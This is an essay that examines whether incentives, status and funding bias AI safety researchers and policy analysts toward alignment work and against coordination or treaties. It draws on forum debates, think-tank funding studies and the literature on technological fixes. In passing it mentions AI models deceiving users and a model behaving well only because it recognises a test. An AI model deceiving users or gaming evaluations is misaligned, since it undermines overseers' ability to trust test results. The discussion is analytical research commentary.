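Status can change what people believe without making anyone dishonest. A researcher who has no time to study treaties will take most of her views about them from people she admires. If those people earned their reputations with technical results, she will give their casual remarks about politics more weight than they deserve. She will also hear fewer objections if people who disagree keep quiet for fear of looking naive.

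Scientists have well-known measures of success, such as the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that there is "no h-index for minds changed". Researchers get credit for saying something new, but an official may need to hear the same warning from several people before taking it seriously. Funders tend to treat the later warnings as redundant.

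Persuasion is also slow. The essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An advocate could do good work for a year and have little to show colleagues.

People in AI safety disagree about whether their field looks down on coordination. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch commented on Grace's essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field debates. He wrote that it felt fraught there even to suggest that outsiders might recognise the danger from AI and be worth coordinating with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, called this a "hyperbolic and unfair accusation". He replied that the entire field of AI governance rests on that idea and that nobody finds it controversial.

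Critch answered that he had seen one or two dozen people at the core of the community call governance people delusional or treat them that way. He thought these critics were an influential minority, and said Kokotajlo was someone he wanted to defend. A safety researcher in Berkeley wrote that governance was generally well respected in their circles. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had used the word "crazy" in an earlier exchange with Critch. He said he meant positions Critch had attributed to the community, not Critch's own, but he found it plausible that the forum's culture dismissed views as crazy too quickly.

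They could all be right. A researcher in Berkeley might never notice one or two dozen people, while someone who kept meeting them could be discouraged. Some of the hostility may have been about working for OpenAI instead, since Critch added that dozens of people he had met would see that as a betrayal.

Critch's testimony is not fully independent of Grace's, because he illustrated his complaint with her satirical dialogue and the two of them knew many of the same people. But he adds a report of open scorn, where she mostly described a lack of interest. Scorn can explain the pessimism of a whole field only if it comes from people whose approval the others want, and the only evidence of that in the exchange is Critch's use of the word "influential".

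### Motives that have little to do with money

Grace draws her list of personal motives from conversations about slowing AI and from her own impressions. Some people love the intellectual project of understanding minds well enough to build new ones out of mathematics. They find it deep and interesting, and it is hard for them to feel that they shouldn't take part. Others are grateful for what technology has done for humanity and find it painful to appear to side with the Luddites. Some hope that advanced AI will greatly extend their lives, so a delay could mean dying just before a cure arrives.

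Conflict also discourages people from campaigning for a slowdown. Such a campaign means obstructing other people's projects, which feels harder to justify than working on your own. Those other people are often friends, since many people in AI safety are close to people who build AI. Some in AI safety have described pushing for slower progress as "defecting" against those friends.

Most of these are reasons not to want a slowdown, or not to want to work for one. Something more has to happen before they affect a judgment about whether a slowdown is tractable. Ruth may find it easier to say that a campaign would fail than that she would hate taking part in it. She may also stop considering options too early. Grace suspects that the phrase "slow down AI" makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they drop the subject before reaching duller options, such as asking laboratories to agree on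 when to pause a release. Someone who stops there will honestly report that she knows of no feasible plan.

A researcher's motives and judgment can be very hard to separate. Grace quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that an attempt to slow AI research through regulation would fail because everyone likes jobs and cures for diseases. In the same sentence, he predicted it would make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The first prediction is about politics, but the second might come from fear of losing friends, a sound observation about allies the field needs, or both.

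Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and many of them take the danger seriously, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. If they would punish people for asking, she considers that a drawback to weigh, but she doesn't think asking betrays them. She adds that many people outside AI safety have a stake in the outcome and no friendships with AI researchers to lose. She also answers the charge of Luddism, arguing that a person can love technology and still refuse a dangerous product such as radioactive toothpaste.

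She is not sure that these motives explain why slowing AI has been neglected, and she does not say how common they are. Only love of the intellectual project is especially typical of technical people. A lawyer could also want to live to 200, dislike conflict and have friends at Anthropic. The other motives are therefore a better explanation of why people around AI safety might avoid the subject than of why technical researchers would differ from policy researchers.

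### Evidence that alignment is too hard

Rewards could also distort researchers' judgments of whether safety problems can be solved. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, has argued that safety researchers have little reason to produce evidence that their own problem is too hard. A researcher who showed that no method could work in time would weaken her case for further funding. This would also be difficult to show, because the failure of one method doesn't rule out the others.

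Selective publication could mislead even people who have no stake in the answer. Suppose research groups try 20 approaches to detecting lies in a model, and 5 look promising. If the groups publish all 5 successes but only 5 of the 15 failures, a careful reader who trusts the published results will think that half of such approaches work, when the true figure is a quarter. She would then overestimate how tractable alignment is.

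Researchers do have a reason to show that the problem is serious, because a demonstration that current models deceive their users attracts attention, and probably money. The view that helps researchers' funding and careers most is therefore that alignment is hard enough to need many more researchers, but not so hard that their work would be wasted. This is very close to the attitude being explained, that alignment is "hard but worth attempting". A view that suits researchers' incentives can still be correct. Most cancer researchers presumably think the same about cancer, and they may well be right.

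### What the incentives should rule out

Yudkowsky built his career on alignment but comes close to saying it has little hope of being solved, which people in his position would not do if rewards governed these judgments. In a passage that Grace quotes, he writes that solving alignment within a time limit, or solving it on the first critical try, would each be a terrifying challenge by historical standards, and he thinks humanity faces both at once. In the title of another post, he announced that MIRI, which he co-founded, had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy.

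A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, because Ruth only needs alignment to look better than the alternatives, even if it doesn't look easy. Yudkowsky was gloomy about coordination too, so a technical career could still have seemed to him the least bad choice. But MIRI did not keep ranking technical work first. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* noted in 2025 that the institute, long devoted to technical research, had turned to broader outreach. Its income, reputation and identity had all come from technical work when it made this change, so those rewards cannot easily explain it. MIRI is only one organisation, but the effect should have been strongest in organisations of its kind.

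Pessimism about alignment may also earn people respect by making them look clear-sighted. But if incentives explain both optimism, through salaries, and pessimism, through prestige, then no opinion about alignment could count against the explanation.

Other cases are consistent with incentives shaping judgment, but are weak evidence for it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical safety group Redwood Research, once thought that solving misalignment would take fundamental insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will bother to implement. Technical work now looks easier to him and getting people to act looks harder. We would expect this change if incentives shaped his judgment, but anyone might reach the same view after watching companies skip easy precautions.

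Better tests would compare people who differ in one reward and little else. If pay matters, among company researchers who fear AI, those with the most equity should be more pessimistic about a slowdown than equally trained colleagues with the least. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the idea. People who leave should also become more hopeful after leaving, since those who became hopeful beforehand may have left for that reason.

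Grants for non-technical work grew much faster than grants for technical work between 2022 and 2025, which provides a rough test of this explanation. If the supply of money and jobs had been holding down estimates of how feasible coordination is, those estimates should have risen over the same years. A rise could have other causes, such as frightening new models, but flat estimates would be hard to reconcile with the explanation.

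The status explanation makes different predictions. If researchers hide hopeful views to avoid looking naive, their anonymous answers should be more hopeful than their signed ones. If they have sincerely absorbed their colleagues' pessimism, it should fade when they move somewhere people admire governance work. If neither happens, status probably has little effect on their judgments.

Attachment to technical work should make a researcher more hopeful about alignment and less hopeful about coordination. Across many researchers, then, those most hopeful about alignment should be the least hopeful about treaties. If those most pessimistic about alignment are also the most pessimistic about treaties, as Yudkowsky was, a generally pessimistic temperament or a high estimate of the danger would explain the pattern better than identity does. A survey could test this quite cheaply if the same people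 answered both questions.

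## How policy researchers' incentives could distort their judgments

Policy researchers also have salaries, friends and reputations to protect. Martin, a hypothetical person like Ruth, left a law firm for a think tank in Brussels and now writes memos about AI for officials. He needs funders to believe that his memos change something, which could make him too hopeful about policy in general. He also needs officials to keep reading his memos, which could make him too pessimistic about proposals as ambitious as an international limit on advanced AI.

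### Why policy work has to look promising

When a think tank applies for a grant, it has to explain how its work would make the world safer. A researcher there might write that officials will read his memo, a law will change, and companies will then behave differently. Even if he privately thinks each step is unlikely, he can't easily tell the funder that doubling his budget would achieve almost nothing.

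Funders sometimes leave fields that look hopeless. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations stopped funding nuclear security work because they saw few chances for grants to change policy. More recently, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations left the field of nuclear risk for lack of measurable progress. Analysts who have seen this happen have a strong incentive to report progress. Those who can't report any may lose their jobs, so the analysts who remain may be more hopeful on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

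Policy researchers can also overestimate their own influence because it is hard to tell who caused a policy change. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) says that about 70% of the work at his think tank, CeSIA, consists of memos and letters that outsiders never see. He credits private work inside institutions with many of the important decisions in AI policy, though he says CeSIA had no part in most of them. A colleague objected that public pressure might have made those decisions possible, and he partly agreed. If five groups brief the official who adds a clause to a law, and each sincerely believes it was half responsible, their estimates add up to 250% of the credit.

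### How far to discount an advocate

Segerie also wrote *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, where he says US AI governance should go from about 3.6 researchers per advocate to equal numbers, or even to three advocates per researcher. Organisations like his would gain from that change, and he calls his position "either a conflict of interest or two years of data" and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

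Some of Segerie's evidence comes from people with less at stake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the risk of AI taking over falls from about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is to about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since raised the lower figure to about 19%. But these are estimates of how much an agreement would help. Segerie relies largely on his own experience of meeting officials to judge whether more advocates could bring one about.

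He reports that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums did not know that serious people consider AI a big problem. He finds this hopeful, since people who have never heard an argument might still accept it. He also says that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He says this number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but the two claims are hard to reconcile. If a handful means five, reaching 40 by mid-2026 takes three doublings in about three and a half years, or one every fourteen months. Growth may have sped up recently, but the shorter doubling time makes advocacy look more successful.

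Another of his numbers made the subject look more neglected than it was. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact words and found "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check each submission for the idea itself, which found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added a correction, and also had a model read the submissions most likely to discuss the subject. Only about nine mentioned extinction or a comparable disaster, so his broader claim that very few did seems right.

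The errors in these figures favour his case, but some of his other statements do not. He thinks Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, and the company's White House meeting afterwards may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society organisation combined. He also had no long-standing liking for policy work, having moved from technical safety two years earlier and at first found private work with officials "alien and slightly distasteful". His hopes for advocacy may come from what he has learned since, or from making the case so often, as experiments on self-persuasion would suggest.

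### Success that comes from asking for less

Segerie judges his own success mainly by how often official documents that will change AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so he thinks a high count mostly shows that the world has shaped CeSIA. He worries that an organisation can do better on this measure by moving further inside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable.

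Suppose Martin makes ten recommendations in a year. Eight are modest, and two would strictly limit AI development. Officials adopt six of the modest ones, so his success rate is 60%. The next year he makes only eight recommendations, all modest. Officials again adopt six, and his rate rises to 75%. He has no more influence than before, and officials might have adopted most of the six without him. But his annual report looks better, and he may sincerely conclude that policy work is becoming more effective.

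This could leave him too optimistic about small measures while he learns nothing about large ones. He will also have little evidence that the small measures work, because a citation shows only that an official liked the recommendation.

### What access costs

Segerie says that two or three people in the executive in Paris matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament. He describes a "bazooka" advocate, who comes to a meeting to deliver an urgent message whatever the official wants to talk about. The advocate he calls a "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's real concern.

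Someone who annoys a president's adviser may lose most of their access, because the few people who matter all know one another, whereas someone who annoys a member of parliament can try hundreds of others. An ambitious proposal therefore puts Martin's own access at immediate risk, while any benefit is uncertain and would go to everyone.

His caution could gradually become a belief that treaties are infeasible. He might begin by leaving them out of his memos to preserve goodwill. He would then spend no time working out what inspectors could check or what China might accept, and nobody would send him good treaty proposals. After a few years he could honestly say that he had never seen a plausible treaty. When Ruth asks him whether one is feasible, his "no" might mean that governments would refuse, or only that he would look foolish for suggesting it.

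In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie describes a joint submission that about ten civil society organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign he started, but their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They hoped the submission would get them access to officials, and worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss all of it. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign. He pressed the group to name the risks, and CeSIA eventually sent its own submission that named them.

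CeSIA had also censored itself by removing the page about risks from its website after someone argued for the change. Segerie now thinks this was a mistake, because the site looks a little more institutional but the organisation loses in the long term. He also regrets removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the red lines campaign's list of common questions. He shares the worry that an organisation will lose its "seat at the table" if officials see it as an advocate, since officials invite CeSIA partly because it seems serious.

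He doesn't name the ten organisations, and he wants people to speak more frankly, so outsiders have reason to be careful about relying on his account of their motives. His stories about CeSIA are more credible because they embarrass him. He also says that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely with him about extinction obscure the message in public. If so, the pressure has changed what they say about the danger but not what they believe. They may be equally hopeful about a treaty in private, though his examples are about whether people name risks, not how they judge agreements.

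Their silence can still mislead other people. An official who has never heard why anyone fears losing control of AI has no reason to consider a treaty to prevent it. Ruth, who has no time to attend these meetings, may read the modest requests in public submissions and conclude that experts think governments would accept nothing stronger.

### Whether the fear is accurate

In the 2023 dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka of LessWrong discussed these habits with someone who had moved to Washington. The other participant had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Other staffers had warned, without specific evidence, that the subject would be badly received. The participant still thought governance people often overestimate the downsides of honesty and underestimate its benefits. This opinion carries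 some weight because the participant had grown more sympathetic to governance people's caution after moving to Washington.

Habryka made a stronger complaint, that for about five years governance people had usually been the loudest in urging others to say less about extinction in public. In 2023 various people ignored that advice and published open letters and articles, and he thought these were what had moved policy. He acknowledged another explanation, that politicians would have laughed at the same statements before ChatGPT. If so, the advice may have been right in 2021 even though it was wrong by 2023.

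ControlAI's campaign provides a rough test of policy experts' judgments. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour recalls that before the campaign began, many policy experts warned that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 British representatives. In January the House of Lords held one debate that began with extinction risks and another about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. If the experts meant that politicians would refuse to listen, they were wrong about quite a few politicians.

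The cautious experts may still have been right about what politicians would do next. A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* did not accept the signatures of 35 members of parliament as good evidence that the approach was working. A backbencher risks fairly little by signing a statement, and Segerie notes that people with real power generally can't sign one. Alfour also has an interest in the approach succeeding, because ControlAI depends on it. His campaign tested how legislators react, but many of the cautious experts may have been thinking of ministries.

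### When modest wording is good tactics

Careful language sometimes gets ambitious ideas into official documents. Segerie's example is a draft UNESCO report on red lines that covered how people use AI but hardly mentioned how AI systems might behave. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on dangerous AI behaviour, and UNESCO's working group included it. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblower protection and severe-risk thresholds to an international questionnaire for AI companies. An outsider demanding a moratorium would probably not have had either opportunity.

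Some policies also don't require agreement about extinction. An official can support mandatory incident reporting because of fraud or cyberattacks, and explaining loss of control might take up the whole meeting. Segerie accepts that advisers can reasonably be less blunt in a first meeting if the policy can succeed without that explanation. But he warns that a measure adopted without its underlying reason is brittle, because officials won't know how to defend it when circumstances change. An adviser who never explains the danger also risks becoming "a sycophant".

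A belief about risk can also lead someone to make modest requests. Segerie finds that people who work inside institutions tend to think several imperfect safeguards will together provide much of the protection needed, while outside campaigners think the whole approach has to change. If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time. But if a single ability, such as planning far ahead, lets an AI defeat all three, they could still fail together 20% of the time. Someone who thinks the failures are mostly independent has a good reason to spend a career adding safeguards, and it isn't clear that access to ministers produced that belief.

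### The nuclear comparison

The closest studied parallel comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas summarise their investigation of 45 top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. They checked who funded each one and interviewed analysts and the managers who award grants.

All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or both. Funders who want to abolish the weapons gave very little by comparison. However, the second category probably includes every NATO government, so a grant from a small member's foreign ministry would count.

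Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst said a major funder's intervention had led to an entire project being cancelled. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) adds the case of an institute that went bankrupt when a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons withdrew its money. A former employee was sure the reasons were political, because the institute had criticised deterrence. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for more openness about think-tank funding.

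Self-censorship was much more common. Egeland and Pelopidas say that most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to it, and all of them considered it a serious problem for the field. (Responsible Statecraft reported "nearly all" instead of "most".) Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems wasn't much interested in the research the company paid for. The company wanted to improve its brand, and hoped that recipients would hesitate to say anything that might harm it.

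Egeland and Pelopidas think the most important influence comes earlier, when funders choose which institutes and questions to support. This can produce a misleading consensus among people who all say what they believe. If 100 analysts were evenly split on whether a treaty is feasible, and funders supported 40 of the sceptics and 10 of the others, 80% of the 50 who kept their jobs would be sceptics, even though nobody had changed their mind or hidden their view.

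The study has limits, some of which its authors point out. Most think tanks don't publish the exact size of their donations, and for some of them this money was a small part of the budget. Because all 45 accepted it, the researchers could not compare them with similar institutes that refused. The interviews are good evidence that funding made some analysts more cautious, but they don't show how different those analysts' conclusions would have been without it. The authors also say that they value the work of many of these think tanks and don't consider all of it biased.

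Funders can influence analysts in AI policy as they can in this field, but perhaps in a different direction. Some of the largest funders of AI safety fear a catastrophe and want governments to act. Their funding might give an advantage to analysts who take extinction seriously, even if other pressures make those analysts cautious about what they ask governments to do.

### Who pays and hires AI policy staff

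Open Philanthropy has funded advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. Staff also move between institutions. Segerie founded ML4Good, which runs training camps in AI safety, and says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in places such as the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. CeSIA works with the EU AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation by AI systems. CeSIA is therefore trying to influence an office that it also works with and that employs some ML4Good alumni.

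These connections may exist simply because few people know the subject and several employers want them. They give Martin another reason to sound reasonable, because the official reading his memo might interview him for a job next year. Working closely with the office could make him more dependent on it, but could also teach him which proposals it can carry out.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka said he had often heard that people in Washington recruited others worried about extinction into important policy jobs, then asked them to play down how well they knew one another. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement had lost a lot of trust after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had close links to it. Before the discussion, two Politico articles had described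 a network of effective altruists in Washington with unaccountable power, and Habryka was fairly glad they had been published.

The other participant thought some of the stigma was unfair, since journalists tended to mention the movement's scandals but not its long work on catastrophic risk. But this participant thought it fair to raise a common criticism, that links with OpenAI and Anthropic create conflicts of interest. Both participants were largely describing what they had seen or heard from friends, so their accounts can't show how common the secrecy was. Even so, an analyst who hides a relevant grant or friendship prevents readers from allowing for it, as they can with Segerie, who told them what he stood to gain.

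### Errors that don't cancel

Martin needs to show impact and keep his access. These pressures push some of his estimates in the same direction, but they conflict on others.

| Martin's estimate of | Effect of needing to show impact | Effect of needing access |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that officials adopt a small measure, such as incident reporting | Too high | Too high, if he asks only for things they already accept |
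| How much that measure would reduce the danger | Too high | Probably little effect |
| The chance that governments agree to limit advanced AI | Too high, if his think tank campaigns for a limit | Too low |

Martin's advice can be badly wrong even when he overestimates one policy's chances and underestimates another's. Suppose officials have a 50% chance of adopting an incident-reporting law and governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to limit advanced AI. Martin puts the chances at 70% and 2%. His average estimate is 36%, fairly close to the true average of 30%. But he thinks the law is thirty-five times as likely as the agreement, when it is only five times as likely. If Ruth asks him which one to work on, he will steer her away from the agreement far too strongly.

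A campaigner at ControlAI has an incentive to make the opposite mistake, because her job makes little sense unless politicians will act on extinction risk. Averaging her estimate with Martin's would help if their errors were about the same size. But a minister's adviser who meets only people with reasonable requests may never meet her. He might hear Martin's 2% from four think tanks and treat their estimates as independent, even though all four would lose access to him if they sounded much more hopeful.

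## The case that the judgments rest on reasons, not bias

Ruth's salary and Martin's need for access may explain what they think about a treaty, but neither affects whether governments would sign one. Someone who expects more from alignment than from coordination may have compared the two carefully and be right. One general reason for expecting more from technical work predates the AI safety field by decades.

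### Changing machines instead of people

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). The term means using engineering to get around a social problem.

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are harder than technical ones because they arise when many individuals behave in harmful ways. Solving one requires persuading all those people to give up something they want now for a benefit that comes later and goes mostly to others. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple.

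Contraception was his main example of a fix still to come. A woman has to accept an intrauterine device only once, whereas the pill works only if she stays motivated every day. He also borrowed the campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would cut traffic deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

Weinberg also thought the feasibility of a technical project was easier to assess, at least once engineers understood the science behind it. Engineers can tell whether a reactor produces power, but nobody can say exactly when a city has been renewed. If he was right, technical researchers may be more confident about technical work simply because they have better information about it.

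His own forecasts are a reason for caution. He had little doubt that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would desalinate seawater on many of the world's dry coasts, but nothing close to that happened. He also ran a government laboratory while urging the government to have its laboratories work on social problems. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) adds that he was careful about the feasibility of technological fixes when writing for social scientists, but optimistic when speaking to engineering graduates.

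A good alignment method could resemble the intrauterine device. If a company could make its models reliable once, at little cost, its millions of users would not have to be careful every day, and competitors might copy the method because customers want reliable products. But contraception depends on the choices of countless families, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Grace's question about four executives agreeing to a pause is persuasive because there are so few companies. If thousands of groups could build dangerous systems, both arranging a pause and getting every group to use the alignment method would become the kind of problem Weinberg described.

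Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect takes social action. His example of an unstable fix was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but could give the social engineer more options and more time. Anyone who works on alignment for Weinberg's reasons should therefore still want somebody to work on coordination.

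### Three rules for a technological fix

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to work out when such fixes succeed, in a short article for *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains. Researchers have studied both for a long time, but no method of teaching reading has ever been as clearly effective as a vaccine. Curry (2016), in *Some realism about technological fixes*, reprints long extracts from the article, including its three rules:

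- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all of these conditions. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its effectiveness is hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic technology for more than two centuries.

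Sarewitz and Nelson also applied the rules to climate change. Solar panels and nuclear reactors reduce emissions only if a whole economy changes how it uses energy, and people keep arguing about which of them helps most. A machine that takes carbon dioxide out of the air acts on the problem directly, and people can count the tonnes it removes. Sarewitz and Nelson thought such machines deserved far more attention, though they did not predict success.

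Whether alignment contains the cause and effect depends on the danger. If the danger is that an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended, a method that gives it the intended goals acts on the problem as directly as air capture does. But that method does nothing about a developer with bad intentions. One critic of the field's focus on alignment has pointed out that nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, and we are still in danger from nuclear war. Aligning one company's model also may not protect anybody from another company's, whereas a vaccine protects the person who receives it even when the neighbours refuse.

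Alignment probably does worst on clear criteria for success. Ruth can usefully measure how many planted lies her detector catches, but a model might behave well because it recognises a test, and a method that works on today's models might fail on much more capable ones. Informed people also disagree about whether the problem is already solved, which shows that the criteria are unclear. The same critic thinks alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, while Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher whom Grace quotes on the likely failure of regulation, expects future AI to differ from current systems in ways that make alignment much harder.

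Current AI systems share a technical core. Developers train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so a safety technique that works on one model can often be tried on the next. The lack of a good theory may not prevent progress, since the first vaccine came from trial and error and folk wisdom. But if Byrnes is right about future systems, researchers could spend years improving a core that those systems don't share.

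Alignment therefore meets some of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for some of the danger. When a problem fails the rules, they say, funders should expect new knowledge and new approaches, but success only in the long term, if at all, and a significant chance of failure. That is a reasonable case for funding research, but a much weaker one for anyone who needs the answer within a few years.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard core to improve. They still recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, and suggest that experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three. The combined score should rise with each individual score and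 be zero if any of them is zero.

Several formulas meet their conditions but can give quite different answers. Suppose an expert scores alignment research 0.6 for cause and effect, 0.3 for clear criteria and 0.5 for a technical core. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09, while taking the lowest gives 0.3. Two people who agree about every detail of alignment research could therefore differ by a factor of about three on how promising it looks, because they use different formulas.

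None of this makes coordination easier. Sarewitz and Nelson warn that improving results becomes much harder when people have to apply knowledge through incentives, organisations or public policy, and an AI treaty would need all three. Tools for checking compliance might be easier to improve. A device that reports what a chip is being used for would directly address undetected cheating, engineers could test it by trying to fool it, and it would build on existing chips. It would be a technological fix for part of the coordination problem, which suggests that the choice between technical work and coordination is partly a false one.

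Vaccines are a generous comparison for AI safety methods. Sarewitz's *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls them "an exception, not an exemplar" because their benefits are unusually quick and certain. Later in 2021, about 60 million Americans still had not taken a covid vaccine. Francis Collins, who was retiring as head of the National Institutes of Health, wondered whether "we underinvested in research on human behavior" (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). If so many people declined a free vaccine, some companies would probably decline a safety method that made their models slower or more expensive.

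### What technical researchers know about limits on AI

Ruth also knows things about AI that a diplomat may not. A trained model is a file, so a thief or a careless employee can copy it, which nobody can do with a uranium enrichment plant. A new training method can spread even faster, because it may take only a few pages to describe.

Better methods also weaken any limit on computing power. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, and improved methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could legally train a system that once required eight times the limit. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities than the last.

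Engineers will recognise that when violations are rare, even a fairly accurate verification tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 permitted computing jobs and 5 forbidden ones, using a tool that catches 80% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones. They will get about 104 alarms, of which 4 are real. Governments would have to investigate about 25 innocent jobs, many of them commercially secret, for every violation they found.

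These facts could justify Ruth in being somewhat more pessimistic than Martin. But technical knowledge can also make someone more hopeful. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily. An engineer might also know how to cut the false alarms by combining several kinds of evidence. Whether 25 wasted investigations per violation would wreck a treaty depends on how governments behave. Ruth has no special knowledge of that, and the record of earlier treaties is more relevant than her technical knowledge.

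If technical facts explain the disagreement, it should shrink once Ruth explains them to Martin. He can understand that people can copy a model without knowing how to train one. If he understands the facts and still thinks a limit is feasible, either he knows something about governments that she doesn't, or one of them is reasoning badly.

### Working on alignment without giving up on governance

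People can also choose technical work because they are good at it. Suppose Ruth, an average alignment researcher, believes that an average policy researcher reduces the risk five times as much in a year as she does. But she hates meetings and would be only a tenth as effective as one, so she would do half as much good in policy as she does now. She should stay in her job, even though she considers coordination five times as tractable.

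People may choose alignment work because it suits their skills, so we can't infer what they believe about coordination from the number who work on alignment. Fit is a less convincing explanation of what people say about coordination, and Grace was complaining about people who dismissed slowing AI in conversation. Someone unsuited to coordination work has a reason not to do it, but that doesn't give them a reason to tell others that coordination is impossible.

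The critic who compared AI to nuclear weapons attributed the emphasis on alignment partly to a community full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems. Byrnes disputed this picture of the field, replying that he works mainly on alignment but often raises other obstacles in public, and that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks constantly about governance and competitive races. Kokotajlo had objected to Critch's complaint in much the same way.

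The critic said he meant how people act, and that most people working on interpretability and similar subjects act as though solving alignment would be enough. Byrnes found this circular, because if you define the safety community as the people who do technical work, its members will of course do technical work. He pointed to MIRI's move from alignment to governance, and guessed that 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical alignment.

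Byrnes thinks that avoiding extinction requires either that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, or that researchers develop adequate safety practices and somebody makes sure the relevant people follow them. He considers all of these very hard. He compares the practices to the most secure type of biological laboratory, which was worth inventing even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in less secure ones. Different people can improve the laboratories, campaign for their use and oppose the riskiest experiments, all at the same time.

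Simple arithmetic supports this division of labour. If the chance of finding adequate practices is 10%, and the chance that everyone who needs to follow them would then do so is 20%, the chance of both is 2%. Doubling either of the first two figures raises the chance of both to 4%. A person who thinks about the problem this way has no reason to look down on the half they don't work on.

Byrnes makes it hard to believe that alignment researchers have forgotten about governance. He does less to answer Grace's charge of unequal ambition, because people can discuss governance every day and still agree that it won't work. He himself doubts that the world could refrain from building superintelligence forever. He may well be right, but a ten-year delay might be much easier to get.

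Another participant in the exchange argued for putting alignment first. If people learn to control or align AI systems far more competent than themselves, those systems could help solve the coordination problems that now look hopeless, many of which come from people not being clever or competent enough. This is a more ambitious version of Weinberg's hope that technology will make a social problem easier. But the argument depends on companies solving alignment before one of them builds something dangerous, and they might need coordination to have enough time.

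### Causes of a belief and reasons for it

Even if Ruth has all these reasons, a critic can say she accepts them only because she is an engineer. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though Kekulé is supposed to have thought of it after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail.

Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and also helps to justify it. Similarly, "Ruth is pessimistic because she has seen how easily models leak" explains her view and helps to justify it, while "Ruth is pessimistic because she owns shares in an AI company" only explains it.

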